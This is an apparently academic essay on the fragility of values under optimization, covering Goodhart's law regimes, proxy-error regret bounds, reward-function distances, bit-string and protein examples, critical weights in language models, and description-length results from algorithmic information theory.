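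If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, large errors are rare. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal then delivers 90% of the improvement that selecting directly on the goal would give, no matter how selective we are. This follows from the standard formula for correlated normal variables, so the value is not fragile to such errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group does fall towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly.

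If the errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors far more common, selecting harder can make the true outcome worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough limit that selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. The limit is about the best half of the options for a correlation of 0.9, and the best 14% for 0.99. Selecting the best 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. Even ordinary selection can therefore be too much. By this limit, choosing one applicant out of ten is already too selective for a proxy with a correlation of 0.99.

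*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sorts these results into three regimes: benign, where optimization keeps helping because the goal varies more at the extremes than the error does; weak, where optimization becomes useless; and strong, where it does harm. The original model mostly assumes that the error is independent of the goal, which is unlikely for a real AI. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption and find that dependence doesn't change the regime when very large values are rare for both the goal and the error. For the case where only the error has heavy tails, they give an example where too much optimization still does harm.

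### What counts as a small error

All of these definitions refer to a small error or a slight difference, but what counts as small depends on how we measure it. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a note from the research group Dovetail, gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a value specification. This is essentially a one-bit change, and it makes the optimizer seek the worst possible outcome (a slip of this kind has happened in training a real language model). The error is about as small as an error can be when measured in bits, but as large as possible when measured by what the specification recommends. The note contrasts this with values that behave like a convex loss function, a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. For such a function, such as the squared distance from a target, a small change in the parameters moves the optimum only slightly.

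Even there, counting symbols is misleading. If t is 0.5000, a single-digit misprint that changes it to 0.5001 causes a loss of 0.00000001, while one that changes it to 0.9000 causes a loss of 0.16.

The most popular comment on Katja Grace's post about complexity and fragility mainly argued that two things close together in human concepts may be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world, and that we don't know which distance matters. The commenter wanted to ask which distances human values are fragile under, rather than whether they are fragile. A later reviewer objected that the answer also depends on what does the optimizing, because a flawed objective that ruins the future when an all-out maximizer pursues it might do little harm in a milder system.

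The commenter replied by proposing to state fragility relative to a set of possible changes to the values, a probability density over changes, or a distance. We can then ask whether the states that maximize the altered values, among those the optimizer can reach, are also nearly optimal under the original values. The reviewer agreed with this framing but wasn't sure it would lead to good theorems.

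The commenter also sketched a toy model, which he said had a very long list of problems. It approximates a smooth value near its best state as a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. An error that moves the outcome a distance d in a direction with curvature λ causes a loss of about ½λd². For a shift of 0.1, the loss is 5 units if λ is 1,000 and five millionths of a unit if λ is 0.001. So a value can be much more fragile to errors in some directions than in others.

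To use reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to earn a high score from a reward function, we need a usable distance between the reward function we want and the one the agent learned. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that ordinary distance, which compares rewards number by number, doesn't work. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 moves the reward function a long way but doesn't change which behavior is best. Shrinking every reward to nearly zero puts the function very close to its own negative, though the two rank every pair of policies (complete rules for how to act) in opposite orders.

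Skalse and colleagues fix this by removing the differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, rescaling what remains to a standard size, and then measuring the distance. They prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Any other distance that does both must agree with theirs up to constant factors. So for finite sets of states and actions, there is a distance under which a small enough error is always safe. But the distance depends on the environment, so two reward functions that are close in the training environment may be far apart in another. The result also doesn't help us find a reward function that is close enough to the intended one.

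A simpler guarantee holds if the proxy is nearly right about every option. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) derives it as follows. Suppose f and g never differ by more than ε. The truly best option scores at least max f − ε on the proxy. The option the optimizer chooses scores at least as high on the proxy, and its true value is at most ε below its score. So the regret is at most 2ε. On a scale from 0 to 100, if the proxy is never off by more than one point, the chosen option's true value is at most two points below the best, however strong the optimization.

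This doesn't conflict with the value that drops from 1 to 0 at a sharp edge. Moving its target by slightly more than r is a small error in position, but it changes the rating of some outcomes by 1, the largest amount possible. The guarantee then allows a regret of 2, which rules nothing out because regret can't exceed 1. In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the Dovetail work, Winter Cross accepts that a limit on the largest error anywhere rules out the worst proxies, but doubts that anyone could enforce such a limit, because a change in one tiny region is enough to break it. Checking the proxy on sample cases shows only that it is accurate on similar cases, and a strong optimizer will search for others.

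Overrating an option is also more dangerous than underrating one. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that simplifies to

regret ≤ (max f − max g) + max(g − f).

The last term is the largest overrating of any option. In the railway example, the bound is (0.9 − 1.0) + 1.0 = 0.9, which equals the value lost in the crash. Suppose a proxy rates one excellent plan correctly and underrates 999 others by half. Maximizing it still selects the excellent plan, so there is no regret. If the proxy instead rates 999 plans correctly but gives the highest score to a disaster, maximizing it selects the disaster. An error measure that treats overrating and underrating alike is therefore a poor guide to regret.

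### Worst-case and average-case fragility

Many different proxies have the same amount of error under a given measure. Worst-case regret is the highest regret among these proxies, and average-case regret is the mean, weighted by the probability assigned to each proxy. A value can be very fragile in the worst case but tolerate error on average.

The strongest worst-case result comes from Cross and colleagues. They consider worlds described by a fixed number of continuously varying quantities, such as the positions of atoms in a box, and continuous value functions that run from 0 to 1. Even if training ensures that the proxy and the true value rarely differ by more than a small amount on randomly sampled states, the proxy can still be catastrophic, however small the amount and however rare the larger differences. Such a proxy can match the true value except for a narrow spike at the worst state,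 high enough to give that state the proxy's highest score. If the spike is thin enough, random samples will almost never land on it.

A simple example shows how the harm from a proxy's error depends on optimization strength. Suppose there are a million equally likely outcomes with true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a proxy rates them all correctly except the worst, which it rates highest. A test of 1,000 random outcomes would reveal the mistake about one time in a thousand. If an optimizer picks the outcome the proxy rates highest from 1,000 random candidates, the average true value of its pick is about 0.998. With a million candidates the average falls to 0.37, and with ten million it is practically zero.

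But the theorem holds for every value function of this type, including the squared distance from a target (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), which was forgiving when the only possible error was a shift in the target. If we allow any error that sampling is unlikely to detect, all values are fragile in the worst case, and this fragility is not specific to human values. To say that one value is more fragile than another, we need to restrict the set of errors or assign a probability to each error.

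Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and they call their own spiked proxy not particularly natural. One way to estimate the likelihood is to treat simpler proxies as more probable, since there is evidence that trained networks favor simple functions. But simplicity, like description length, depends on the language, and a suitable choice of language can make a given proxy as probable or improbable as one likes. The estimate would need a language that matches how a real training process behaves, and nobody has established which language does.

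Buckman and colleagues argue that typical results may be close to the worst case, at least when an agent learns from a fixed set of data. There are far more bad policies than good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them. Some bad policies will therefore get scores that are much too high, and an optimizer that uses the scores uncorrected will probably choose one. Their argument is a good reason to worry about random errors across an enormous number of options. It applies less to a proxy whose errors follow a pattern, such as a target that is slightly off.

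In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured average behavior across many small artificial tasks, including grids to cross and random networks of states. They sampled pairs of reward functions, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies increasingly far from it. They then trained agents on each proxy with increasing optimization pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as the pressure increased.

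That figure counts a fall of any size, includes some proxies that were almost unrelated to the true reward, and leaves out proxies that did harm from the start, so it doesn't measure the chance that a small error is catastrophic. Karwowski and colleagues' explanation is more useful here. In these tasks the possible policies form a many-sided solid, and a reward function is a direction in which the agent tries to go as far as it can, which takes it to a corner. If the proxy's direction is only slightly off, the agent usually ends up at the same corner and loses nothing. Past some critical angle it jumps to a different corner, and its loss depends on the true reward there.

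## Long but tolerant, short but unforgiving: four worked cases

The length of a value's description doesn't determine how much error the value can tolerate. In a small artificial world, we can change either one without changing the other. The possible outcomes in this world are all strings of 1,000 bits, and a string's worth depends on how it compares with a target string. One target, c, comes from 1,000 coin tosses, and its shortest description is almost certainly about 1,000 bits long, because random strings hardly ever compress. The other target, z, is 1,000 zeros, which takes only a few bits to describe.

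There are also two ways to score a string. The matching score is the share of positions in which the string agrees with the target. The all-or-nothing score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 otherwise. Both are standard test problems for search algorithms. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) discusses them under the names OneMax and Needle. Two targets and two scores give four values. Stating the scoring rule adds a few bits, but the values that use c remain long and those that use z remain short.

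Now suppose that someone copies the target with 50 bits wrong, and that an optimizer is strong enough to produce exactly the string in the copy. This is how much of the achievable value it secures:

| Target | Matching score | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|
| c, random (about 1,000 bits) | 95% | 0% |
| z, all zeros (a few bits) | 95% | 0% |

Changing the target changes the description length enormously without affecting the loss. The loss varies enormously with the scoring rule, which has no effect on the description length. So an AI that gets 950 bytes of Arbital's 1,000-byte specification right might secure 95% of the value or none of it, and we can't tell which from the length of the specification.

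This would hold for any two targets. Flipping every string's bits in the positions where c has a 1 turns c into z, but any two strings still differ in as many places as before, so whatever is true of wrong bits in c is also true of wrong bits in z. Doerr calls a change of target in OneMax just a "re-labeling" of the strings. The percentages would also be the same for a million coin tosses with 50,000 bits wrong, and a million bits is far more than any difference between reasonable description languages.

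With the matching score, stronger optimization helps even when the target is faulty. If the optimized string matches the faulty target at a share q of positions, it matches the true target on average at a share 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q), or 0.05 + 0.9q. That share rises steadily from 50% for a random string to 95% for a perfect copy of the faulty target. Picking the best of a billion random strings using the correct target would give a match of only about 60%.

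The scores also differ in how easily we could correct the mistake. Suppose we can test strings against the true value. With the matching score, we can flip one bit at a time and see whether the score rises, so 1,001 tests are enough to correct any number of errors. Doerr reports that for long strings of n bits, about 2n/log₂ n tests are enough, which would be roughly 200 here. With the all-or-nothing score, every test of a wrong string returns 0, and no method beats trying the strings one by one. Even if we knew that exactly 50 bits were wrong, we would still have about 2^282 strings to try.

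### A narrow target that forgives errors

Suppose a string is acceptable if it matches the target in at least 900 of its 1,000 places. The number of such strings is at most 2^(1,000·H(0.1)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy function. H(0.1) is about 0.469, so at most about 2^469 of the 2^1,000 strings are acceptable. The outcome width is therefore at most about 2^−531, which is the chance of tossing 531 heads in a row.

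Yet a specification can have any 100 of its 1,000 bits wrong and still lead to an acceptable string, just as the outcome with 100 settings could tolerate errors in all of them. An optimizer with the faulty copy lands 50 bits away from the true target, and every string at that distance is acceptable. When targets are narrow, most of them need a fairly long specification to be hit at all, though z is an exception.

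### Deleted bits and misprinted programs

So far every error has been a flipped bit, and the match between c and z depends on this. Suppose instead that the copyist skips the first bit of the target and adds a random bit at the end to keep the length the same. The remaining bits of c all move one place, so the copy agrees with c in only about half its positions. The same error changes at most one bit of z.

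Errors in a program have the reverse effect. The shortest program for c is little more than a list of its bits, so one wrong bit lowers the matching score by 0.1%. The shortest program for z is something like "print 1,000 zeros", and a single misprint can turn it into "print 1,000 ones", which scores 0%. But a long program can be just as fragile. If we stored c encrypted with a cipher that mixes all the bits together, one wrong bit would make it decrypt to a string that matched c in only about half its positions.

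So a long description can be more tolerant or less tolerant than a short one, depending on where the errors get in.

### A million coin tosses

Both c and z are single strings among an astronomical number. A value can also take many bits to specify because it accepts many outcomes that follow no pattern. Suppose we number the outcomes from 1 to 1,048,576 (2^20) and toss a coin for each to decide whether it is acceptable. The outcome width is about 50%, but an exact specification has to record more than a million coin tosses, and it almost certainly can't be much shorter than one bit per toss.

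Suppose 1% of the entries in the list are wrong, scattered at random. Then about 5,200 of the roughly 524,000 outcomes that the list accepts are bad. An optimizer that picks at random from the accepted outcomes gets a good one 99% of the time.

An optimizer might instead choose whichever accepted outcome is easiest to produce. If the errors are unrelated to ease, it still succeeds 99% of the time. But if whoever made the list overlooked a reason why certain shortcuts don't work, the wrongly accepted outcomes may be the easiest ones. In that case the optimizer fails every time, and it would fail even if the easiest outcome were the only wrong entry in the million. The railway agent of Cross and colleagues likewise fails because its one wrong rating is on the outcome it chooses.

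If the optimizer can choose any outcome, an adequate specification is also far shorter than the exact one, because it only has to name one acceptable outcome, which takes a couple of bits on average. The rest of the list becomes useful when circumstances limit the choice. Suppose the optimizer has to choose between two outcomes drawn at random. With the exact list it succeeds 75% of the time, because in the other 25% both outcomes are bad. With 1% of the entries wrong it succeeds 74.5% of the time, and with no list, 50%. So the million-bit specification is useful here, and scattered errors barely make it less so.

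### A hash with one wrong bit

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Suppose an input is worth 1 if its hash is all zeros and 0 otherwise. Describing this rule takes only a few bits for someone who already has SHA-256, and about a page of code if SHA-256 must be included. If hashes behave like random strings, about one input in 2^256 is worth 1.

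If the specification gets one bit of the required hash wrong, an optimizer that satisfies it is certain to fail, because each input has only one hash. Like z under the all-or-nothing score, this real criterion is short to state and unforgiving.

Nobody knows a practical way to find such an input, so the example needs an optimizer with unrealistic computing power. Bitcoin miners work on an easier version, looking for inputs whose hash falls below a threshold, which roughly means that the hash begins with enough zero bits. Suppose the true rule requires 40 leading zero bits. A specification that mistakenly requires 41 always leads to an acceptable input, though the search takes about twice as long. One that requires 39 leads to an acceptable input half the time, and one that requires 30 does so about once in a thousand. The tolerance here depends on the direction of the error, because requiring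 too many zeros only lengthens the search.

### Proteins tolerate one error better than fifteen

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does. Writing out a chain of 300 takes up to about 1,300 bits. That is long compared with z but probably shorter than the code for SHA-256, so proteins count as long and hashes as short only if we leave that code out of the count. A protein sequence specifies a molecule rather than a value, but it lets us see what errors do to a long description in practice.

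Many single errors in a protein have no noticeable effect. *Deep mutational scanning* means making many variants of a protein and testing which ones work. *Deep mutational scanning of essential bacterial proteins can guide antibiotic development* applied this method to three proteins that bacteria can't live without, and looked for the variants that remained after 15 more generations of growth. At about half the positions, the protein could take any amino acid, or any but one.

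Other proteins are less tolerant. *Protein Evolution via Amino Acid and Codon Elimination* cites a figure of about 34% for the chance that a random substitution inactivates one human DNA-repair enzyme. *ProTstab* describes predictions for 929 proteins, ranging from those that tolerate almost all single substitutions to those that tolerate very few.

But one substitution in 300 amino acids is an error of only 0.3%, while the copies of c and z were 5% wrong, which would be 15 substitutions in a protein of that length. *Phenotypic Mutation Rates and the Abundance of Abnormal Proteins in Yeast* models such cases using the average chance that a protein survives each additional substitution. If that chance is 66%, as the figure for the repair enzyme suggests, the enzyme survives five substitutions about 13% of the time and 15 about 0.2% of the time. At the error rate in the table, it is nearly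 as unforgiving as the all-or-nothing score.

This calculation assumes that the substitutions are random and that later ones are no more harmful than the first. A protein can change much more and still work if natural selection removes the harmful changes along the way. Proteins that do the same job in distant species often differ at more than half their positions.

The type of error matters too, as it did for c. A cell reads a gene three letters at a time, so deleting one letter shifts every later group and changes most of the amino acids that follow. The tolerance also depends on what we consider acceptable, and continued growth of bacteria in a laboratory is a fairly low standard. According to *Site-saturation mutagenesis of 500 human protein domains*, changes to single amino acids cause a third of human genetic diseases.

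### Networks that survive rounding but not the loss of one weight

The weights of a neural network, the numbers it learns in training, are a far longer description. A language model with seven billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 112 billion bits, but most of those bits are dispensable. In *Replay the Curvature*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of two large models to about 4.5 bits per weight. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion weights, kept 99.35% of its original benchmark score. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored 100.84% of its original, a small gain that is probably due to chance.

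These errors aren't random, however, because after rounding some weights, the method adjusts the remaining ones to cancel out the effect. It also gives each block of 16 weights its own scale. If a whole matrix shares one scale, a few very large weights stretch it so far that most of the others get rounded to just a few values. *Calibration and Transformation-Free Weight-Only LLMs Quantization via Dynamic Grouping* (2025) reports that every method it compared failed substantially at 4-bit rounding with one scale per matrix.

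When a model's weights are rounded, the small fraction rounded worst can cause most of the added prediction error. *LegoLM* (2026) reports that replacing every weight in Mistral-7B with one of eight shared values raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 261,205%. Keeping the worst-rounded 1% of weights exact reduced the increase to 14%.

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set one weight in Llama-7B to zero, and the model's average accuracy on a set of tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. When they kept that weight and removed 7,000 of the other largest weights, accuracy fell only to 69.2%. The critical weight creates an unusually strong signal that persists through the later layers. Without that weight, the model becomes more likely to predict very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns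 "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top choice is "the", at 9.0%.

Even this weight doesn't have to be exact. Yu and colleagues multiplied such weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that some increases slightly improved accuracy. The model can tolerate a moderate error in the weight's size, but not its removal.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed that removing between one and six known critical weights wrecks text prediction in five models. In five others, they removed the two largest weights and saw no effect. Those models may still have critical weights, because size is a poor guide to which weights matter. Llama-3.2-3B was one of the unaffected models, but Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, cut its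 scores to near zero on most of their tests by removing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million. They chose weights by multiplying each one's size by how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in it. Removing the same number of weights chosen by either factor alone did much less harm.

We should be careful about applying this to values. These tests measure what a model can do, and a model that produces gibberish isn't pursuing a slightly wrong goal. Optimization also doesn't specifically target the critical weights, although researchers can search for them on purpose. Still, the results show that we can't predict the harm from either the number of wrong weights or the size of the errors.

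We also can't tell from the length of a model's description how much damage it will tolerate. LLaDA-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are language models with about eight billion weights each, so they take roughly the same number of bits to write down. LLaDA-8B generates text by filling in blanks, while Llama-3.1-8B writes one word after another. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one channel, a single position in the lists of numbers that pass between layers, makes LLaDA-8B repeat itself whatever the prompt. Removing the corresponding channel from Llama-3.1-8B lowers its accuracy only a little. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports similar repetition in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks, after the removal of three of its 6,144 subnetworks. In a company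 blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) describes removing suspected critical weights from several mixture-of-experts models. Only Qwen3 stopped producing coherent text. Wesel suspects that its training let the subnetworks specialize more, leaving fewer backups for what each one does, but he didn't test this.

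## Where the two properties are mathematically linked

Length and error tolerance can vary independently, but length is mathematically linked to outcome width, the share of outcomes that are acceptable. If that share is reasonably large, a short description can pick out an acceptable outcome. So if no short description can, acceptable outcomes must be rare. The converse does not hold, because a short description can sometimes pick out an acceptable outcome even when such outcomes are rare. This link is easy to mistake for one between length and fragility, partly because rarity is also measured in bits.

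### Bits of selection

Suppose a process tries outcomes at random until it finds an acceptable one. If a share p of outcomes is acceptable, this takes 1/p tries on average, which corresponds to log₂(1/p) bits of selection. If one outcome in 1,024 is acceptable, the search takes ten bits, and halving that share adds one more.

Bits of selection measure how rare the acceptable outcomes are, not how long it takes to describe them. With the all-or-nothing score, hitting the all-zeros target z takes 1,000 bits of selection, though z can be described in only a few bits. The list of a million coin tosses has a long description, but half the outcomes are acceptable, so hitting one takes a single bit of selection.

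For random targets, though, the two numbers can nearly coincide. Suppose again that a string is acceptable if it matches the random target c in at least 900 of its 1,000 places. By exact count, the outcome width is about 2^−535, so hitting an acceptable string takes about 535 bits of selection. Describing one takes almost as many, because any given string is acceptable for only about one possible target in 2^535. There are fewer than 2^525 descriptions shorter than 525 bits, so together they can produce acceptable strings for fewer than one target in 1,000. For a typical random target, describing an acceptable string therefore takes at least 525 bits, while for z, which has the same outcome width, it takes only a few. Anyone who pictures human values as a random string could substitute one number for the other without noticing.

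### Weighting outcomes by their programs

So far every string has counted equally. We could instead feed random coin tosses to an interpreter as if they were a program, and weight each outcome by the probability that the interpreter prints it. The weight of an outcome x is then

m(x) = the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that print x.

To keep the total from exceeding 1, the language must not allow one complete program to be the beginning of another. If K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in such a language, then, in the form that *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives, the coding theorem is

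−log₂ m(x) = K(x) ± a constant,

where the constant depends on the language but not on x. *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (2012) credits the result to Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin.

The easy half of the theorem is that the weight of x is at least 2^−K(x), because the shortest program for x alone contributes that much. The other half is that all the longer programs for x together raise its weight by no more than a constant factor. If they raised it much further, x would be so probable that an efficient code, which gives probable outcomes short code words, would provide a program for x shorter than its shortest program.

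This weighting favors outcomes with short descriptions, so it gives z far more weight than c, even though the two targets have equal weight when all strings count equally.

A set of acceptable outcomes weighs at least as much as its simplest member, so if the set has very little weight, none of its members has a short description. Narrowness tracks the shortest adequate specification only if the converse also holds, meaning that a heavy set must have a simple member. Epstein and Levin (2011) point out in *Sets Have Simple Members* that this isn't obvious, because a set might contain enough complicated outcomes to be heavy without any simple ones, even though each complicated outcome weighs less than each simple one. A counting argument, which works for any weighting, shows why this doesn't happen in ordinary cases.

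### One list for every value

Suppose we know only that the true value is one of N possible values, and that at least a share p of outcomes is acceptable under each. If we draw a list of k outcomes at random, the probability that it contains nothing acceptable under a particular value is at most (1 − p)^k, which is at most e^(−pk). So the average number of values under which the list contains no acceptable outcome is at most N·e^(−pk).

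If k is greater than ln(N)/p, that average is below 1. Some list must do at least as well as the average, and the number of values it fails must be a whole number, so it fails none. So some list of this length contains an acceptable outcome for each of the N values.

Suppose p is 1/1,000 and N is 2^1,000,000, one value for each specification of exactly a million bits. Then ln(N) is about 693,147, and a list of about 693 million outcomes is long enough to include an acceptable one for every value. Numbering the entries takes 30 bits, so given the list, we can name an acceptable outcome in 30 bits for a value that may take a million bits to state exactly.

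The number of bits is roughly log₂(1/p) + log₂(ln N). About ten of the 30 bits come from selecting for a one-in-1,000 target. The rest depend on the logarithm of the length of the exact specification, so doubling that length to two million bits adds one bit. Most of these extra bits are needed only for the values that are hardest to cover. There is a list of 20,000 outcomes that fails at most about two values in a billion, so 15 bits are enough for nearly all of them.

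A wide target therefore has a short adequate description. If a value in this family has no adequate description under 1,000 bits, even given a list of this kind, then fewer than one outcome in 2^979 is acceptable under that value. Otherwise, the list would provide a shorter description.

Arbital's thesis is that no short specification achieves an adequate amount of value. If that is true and the argument's conditions hold, good futures are extremely rare among possible futures. That wouldn't show that value is fragile, because the random target with the 900-place standard is also extremely narrow, yet it tolerates 100 wrong bits.

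Nor does a narrow target need a long description, as the all-zeros target z shows.

### What the list costs

The 30 bits don't include the bits needed to describe the list. To keep that description short, we need a short program that can print every acceptable set in the family. It can then go through possible lists in a fixed order until it finds one that works for all the sets, so describing the list takes little more than describing the family. One suitable family consists of all the sufficiently wide sets that million-bit programs print within a stated number of steps. We need the time limit because no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

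A similar problem arises if we can't calculate the weighting itself. *Derandomization under Different Resource Constraints* (2022) explains that if we can only approximate the weights from below, more sets turn out to be heavy enough as the calculation continues, and a finished list may contain no members of those sets. Even a computable family could take hundreds of bits to describe, and if Kolmogorov's guess is right, the choice of programming language alone could change that figure by hundreds of bits. So the 30-bit figure is meaningful only once the list is given.

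The result also depends on how we weight outcomes. If the outcomes are all the possible arrangements of the atoms in a room, counted equally, nearly all of them are useless. If acceptable arrangements are as rare as one in 2^(10^25), the argument allows a description of 10^25 bits, so it is almost uninformative. If the outcomes are instead plans that a competent person might propose, one in 1,000 could easily be acceptable.

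Being able to name an acceptable outcome doesn't help much with finding it. Building the list by brute force would mean checking up to 2^1,000,000 programs, and choosing the right entry requires knowing the value. Someone who can recognize an acceptable outcome would find one faster by trying outcomes at random, which takes only 1,000 attempts on average. A name also specifies only one outcome, so it is useless if circumstances rule that outcome out. We could list complete policies instead, but then the argument works only if a reasonable share of policies are acceptable.

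### Wide sets without simple members

Epstein and Levin proved the general result for the weighting by programs. Let D be a set of outcomes and M(D) its total weight. Then, apart from terms that grow only logarithmically,

the shortest K(x) in D ≤ −log₂ M(D) + I(D : H).

H is the halting sequence, an infinite record of which programs stop. I(D : H) is the number of bits that access to this record would save in describing D. This number is close to zero for most sets we could think of. When it is, the length of the simplest member is about equal to the bits of selection for the whole set, so narrowness in this sense tracks the length of the shortest adequate specification.

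Picking a few strings at random is one way to make a set whose members all have long descriptions. Among 1,024 random strings of 1,000 bits, the simplest will usually take about 990 bits to describe. The set is also narrow, because its combined weight is only about 1,024 times that of a typical member, so it fits the theorem.

One exception is the set of all 1,000-bit strings that no program shorter than 990 bits can print. It contains more than 99.9% of all 1,000-bit strings, yet none of its members has a short description. Picking out the set requires knowledge of the halting sequence, because we have to know that no short program will ever print any of its members. Epstein and Levin argue that no process can generate a set with much information about the halting sequence, so such sets exist only as mathematical constructions.

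A value that accepted exactly these strings would be wide and easy to state in words, but it would have no short adequate description. This exception wouldn't matter much in practice, because an optimizer that tossed 1,000 coins would satisfy the value more than 99.9% of the time.

The proof resembles the argument for the list. Epstein and Levin build a list one outcome at a time while tracking a score that rises for heavy sets the list hasn't reached yet. They can always choose the next outcome so that the score rises no more than it would on average, which they call the key point of the proof. *Derandomization under Different Resource Constraints* gives a version whose formula also resembles the one for the list. Its main terms are s + α + 2 log₂ β, where s is the number of bits of selection, α is the length of a description of some probability distribution over sets, and β measures how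 untypical D is of that distribution. The distribution has the same role as the family of possible values.

In a footnote, Epstein and Levin set aside the problem of finding short programs efficiently. They note that results of this kind often don't carry over easily when time is limited, because one-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to be one, so when a value is defined by a hash, an acceptable outcome can be easy to describe but practically impossible to find.

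### How much accuracy each bit buys

The list treats outcomes as either acceptable or not, but we can also ask how accuracy improves as a description gets longer. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, studied this for individual strings. For a string x and a permitted share of errors δ, they define

r_x(δ) = the length of the shortest description of any string that differs from x in at most a share δ of its places.

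If x is a series of n coin tosses, this is almost certainly close to n(1 − H(δ)), where H is the binary entropy function. Accuracy then improves smoothly as we use more bits. That curve comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which deals with averages over a random source.

The curve relating permitted error to shortest description length can differ greatly between strings. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove two restrictions on it, which hold up to small error terms. Permitting more error never makes the shortest description longer, and doubling the number of strings that count as close enough never shortens it by more than one bit. For any curve that satisfies both restrictions and falls to zero when all n-bit strings count as close enough, some n-bit string has a curve that matches it to within an error of order √(n log n).

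One of their examples is a string of a million bits with a complexity of about 732,000 bits. With practically no description, half the string's bits are wrong. As the description grows to about 82,000 bits, the share of wrong bits falls gradually to a third, then drops abruptly to a sixth. Removing the rest of the errors takes the remaining 650,000 bits.

Compare this with a string that consists of 732,000 coin tosses followed by 268,000 zeros. It has almost the same complexity but no jump. The approximate number of bits needed depends on how accurate we want the copy to be:

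| Share of places that must match | String with the jump | Coin tosses, then zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82,000 | 17,000 |
| 80% | 82,000 | 113,000 |
| 100% | 732,000 | 732,000 |

At 70% accuracy, the string with the jump needs nearly five times as many bits as the other, and at 80% it needs fewer. So even if we knew exactly how many bits human values take to specify, we wouldn't know how many an adequate specification takes. We also couldn't predict whether the last few thousand bits of an approximation would improve it slightly or halve its errors. (The table counts wrong bits, which may be a poor guide to lost value.)

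Longer descriptions can also be worse than shorter ones if the data contain noise. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe an experiment that added random noise to a simple picture of a cross, then used ordinary compression software to approximate the best description of the noisy picture at each length. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits, but the best description of about 250 bits differed from the clean cross in only three places. Longer descriptions resembled the clean cross less because they began to record the noise.

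Human behavior may be similar. Wei Dai doubted that a compulsion to curse or gamble is part of what a person values. If he is right, an exact description of people's choices would be longer than an approximate one and further from their values.

### Tolerant weights need fewer bits

The more error a neural network's weights can tolerate, the fewer bits it takes to write them down, which seems to contradict the claim that length and tolerance vary independently. The idea goes back to Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper, *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, which describes a sender who knows the answers to a set of problems and a receiver who knows only the problems. The sender trains a network, sends its weights, and then sends corrections for the network's errors.

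If a weight can vary without doing much harm, the sender can use a stream of random bits to choose its exact value. Once the receiver has the right answers, it can repeat the training, see how far the weight could have varied, and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have carried another message, so Hinton and van Camp subtract them from the weight's description length. Suppose both parties expect weights to be around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Under Hinton and van Camp's formula, a weight centered on 0 that can vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a description length of 2.6 bits. If it can vary with a standard deviation of only 0.001, the description length is 9.2 bits.

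Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, applied the same reasoning to whole regions of weights. A flat minimum is a large connected region in which the network's error stays low and roughly constant. In a sharp minimum, the weights have to be precise to keep the error low. Apart from a constant, the number of bits needed to describe the weights is the negative logarithm of the volume of a box that fits inside the region. These are again bits of selection, because they measure how unlikely a random choice of weights is to land in the box.

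Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also trained networks with a method that searches for flat minima. In one test, noise in the data made an error rate below 9.27% impossible. The ten networks trained this way came within 0.25 percentage points of that limit, while ten conventionally trained networks exceeded it by 1.10 to 1.37 points.

Length and tolerance are linked here because the code gives each weight only as much precision as it needs. The strings c and z had a fixed number of bits, and an error in one bit had the same effect whatever the other bits were.

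In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a serious objection to treating flatness as a property of what a network has learned. In a common type of network, multiplying all the weights in one layer by 1,000 and dividing those in the next layer by 1,000 leaves every output unchanged, but it changes how sensitive the network is to errors in its weights. Suppose a signal passes through two weights that both equal 1. Adding 0.01 to the second raises the output by 1%. After the rescaling, the weights are 1,000 and 0.001, and the same addition makes the output 11 times as large.

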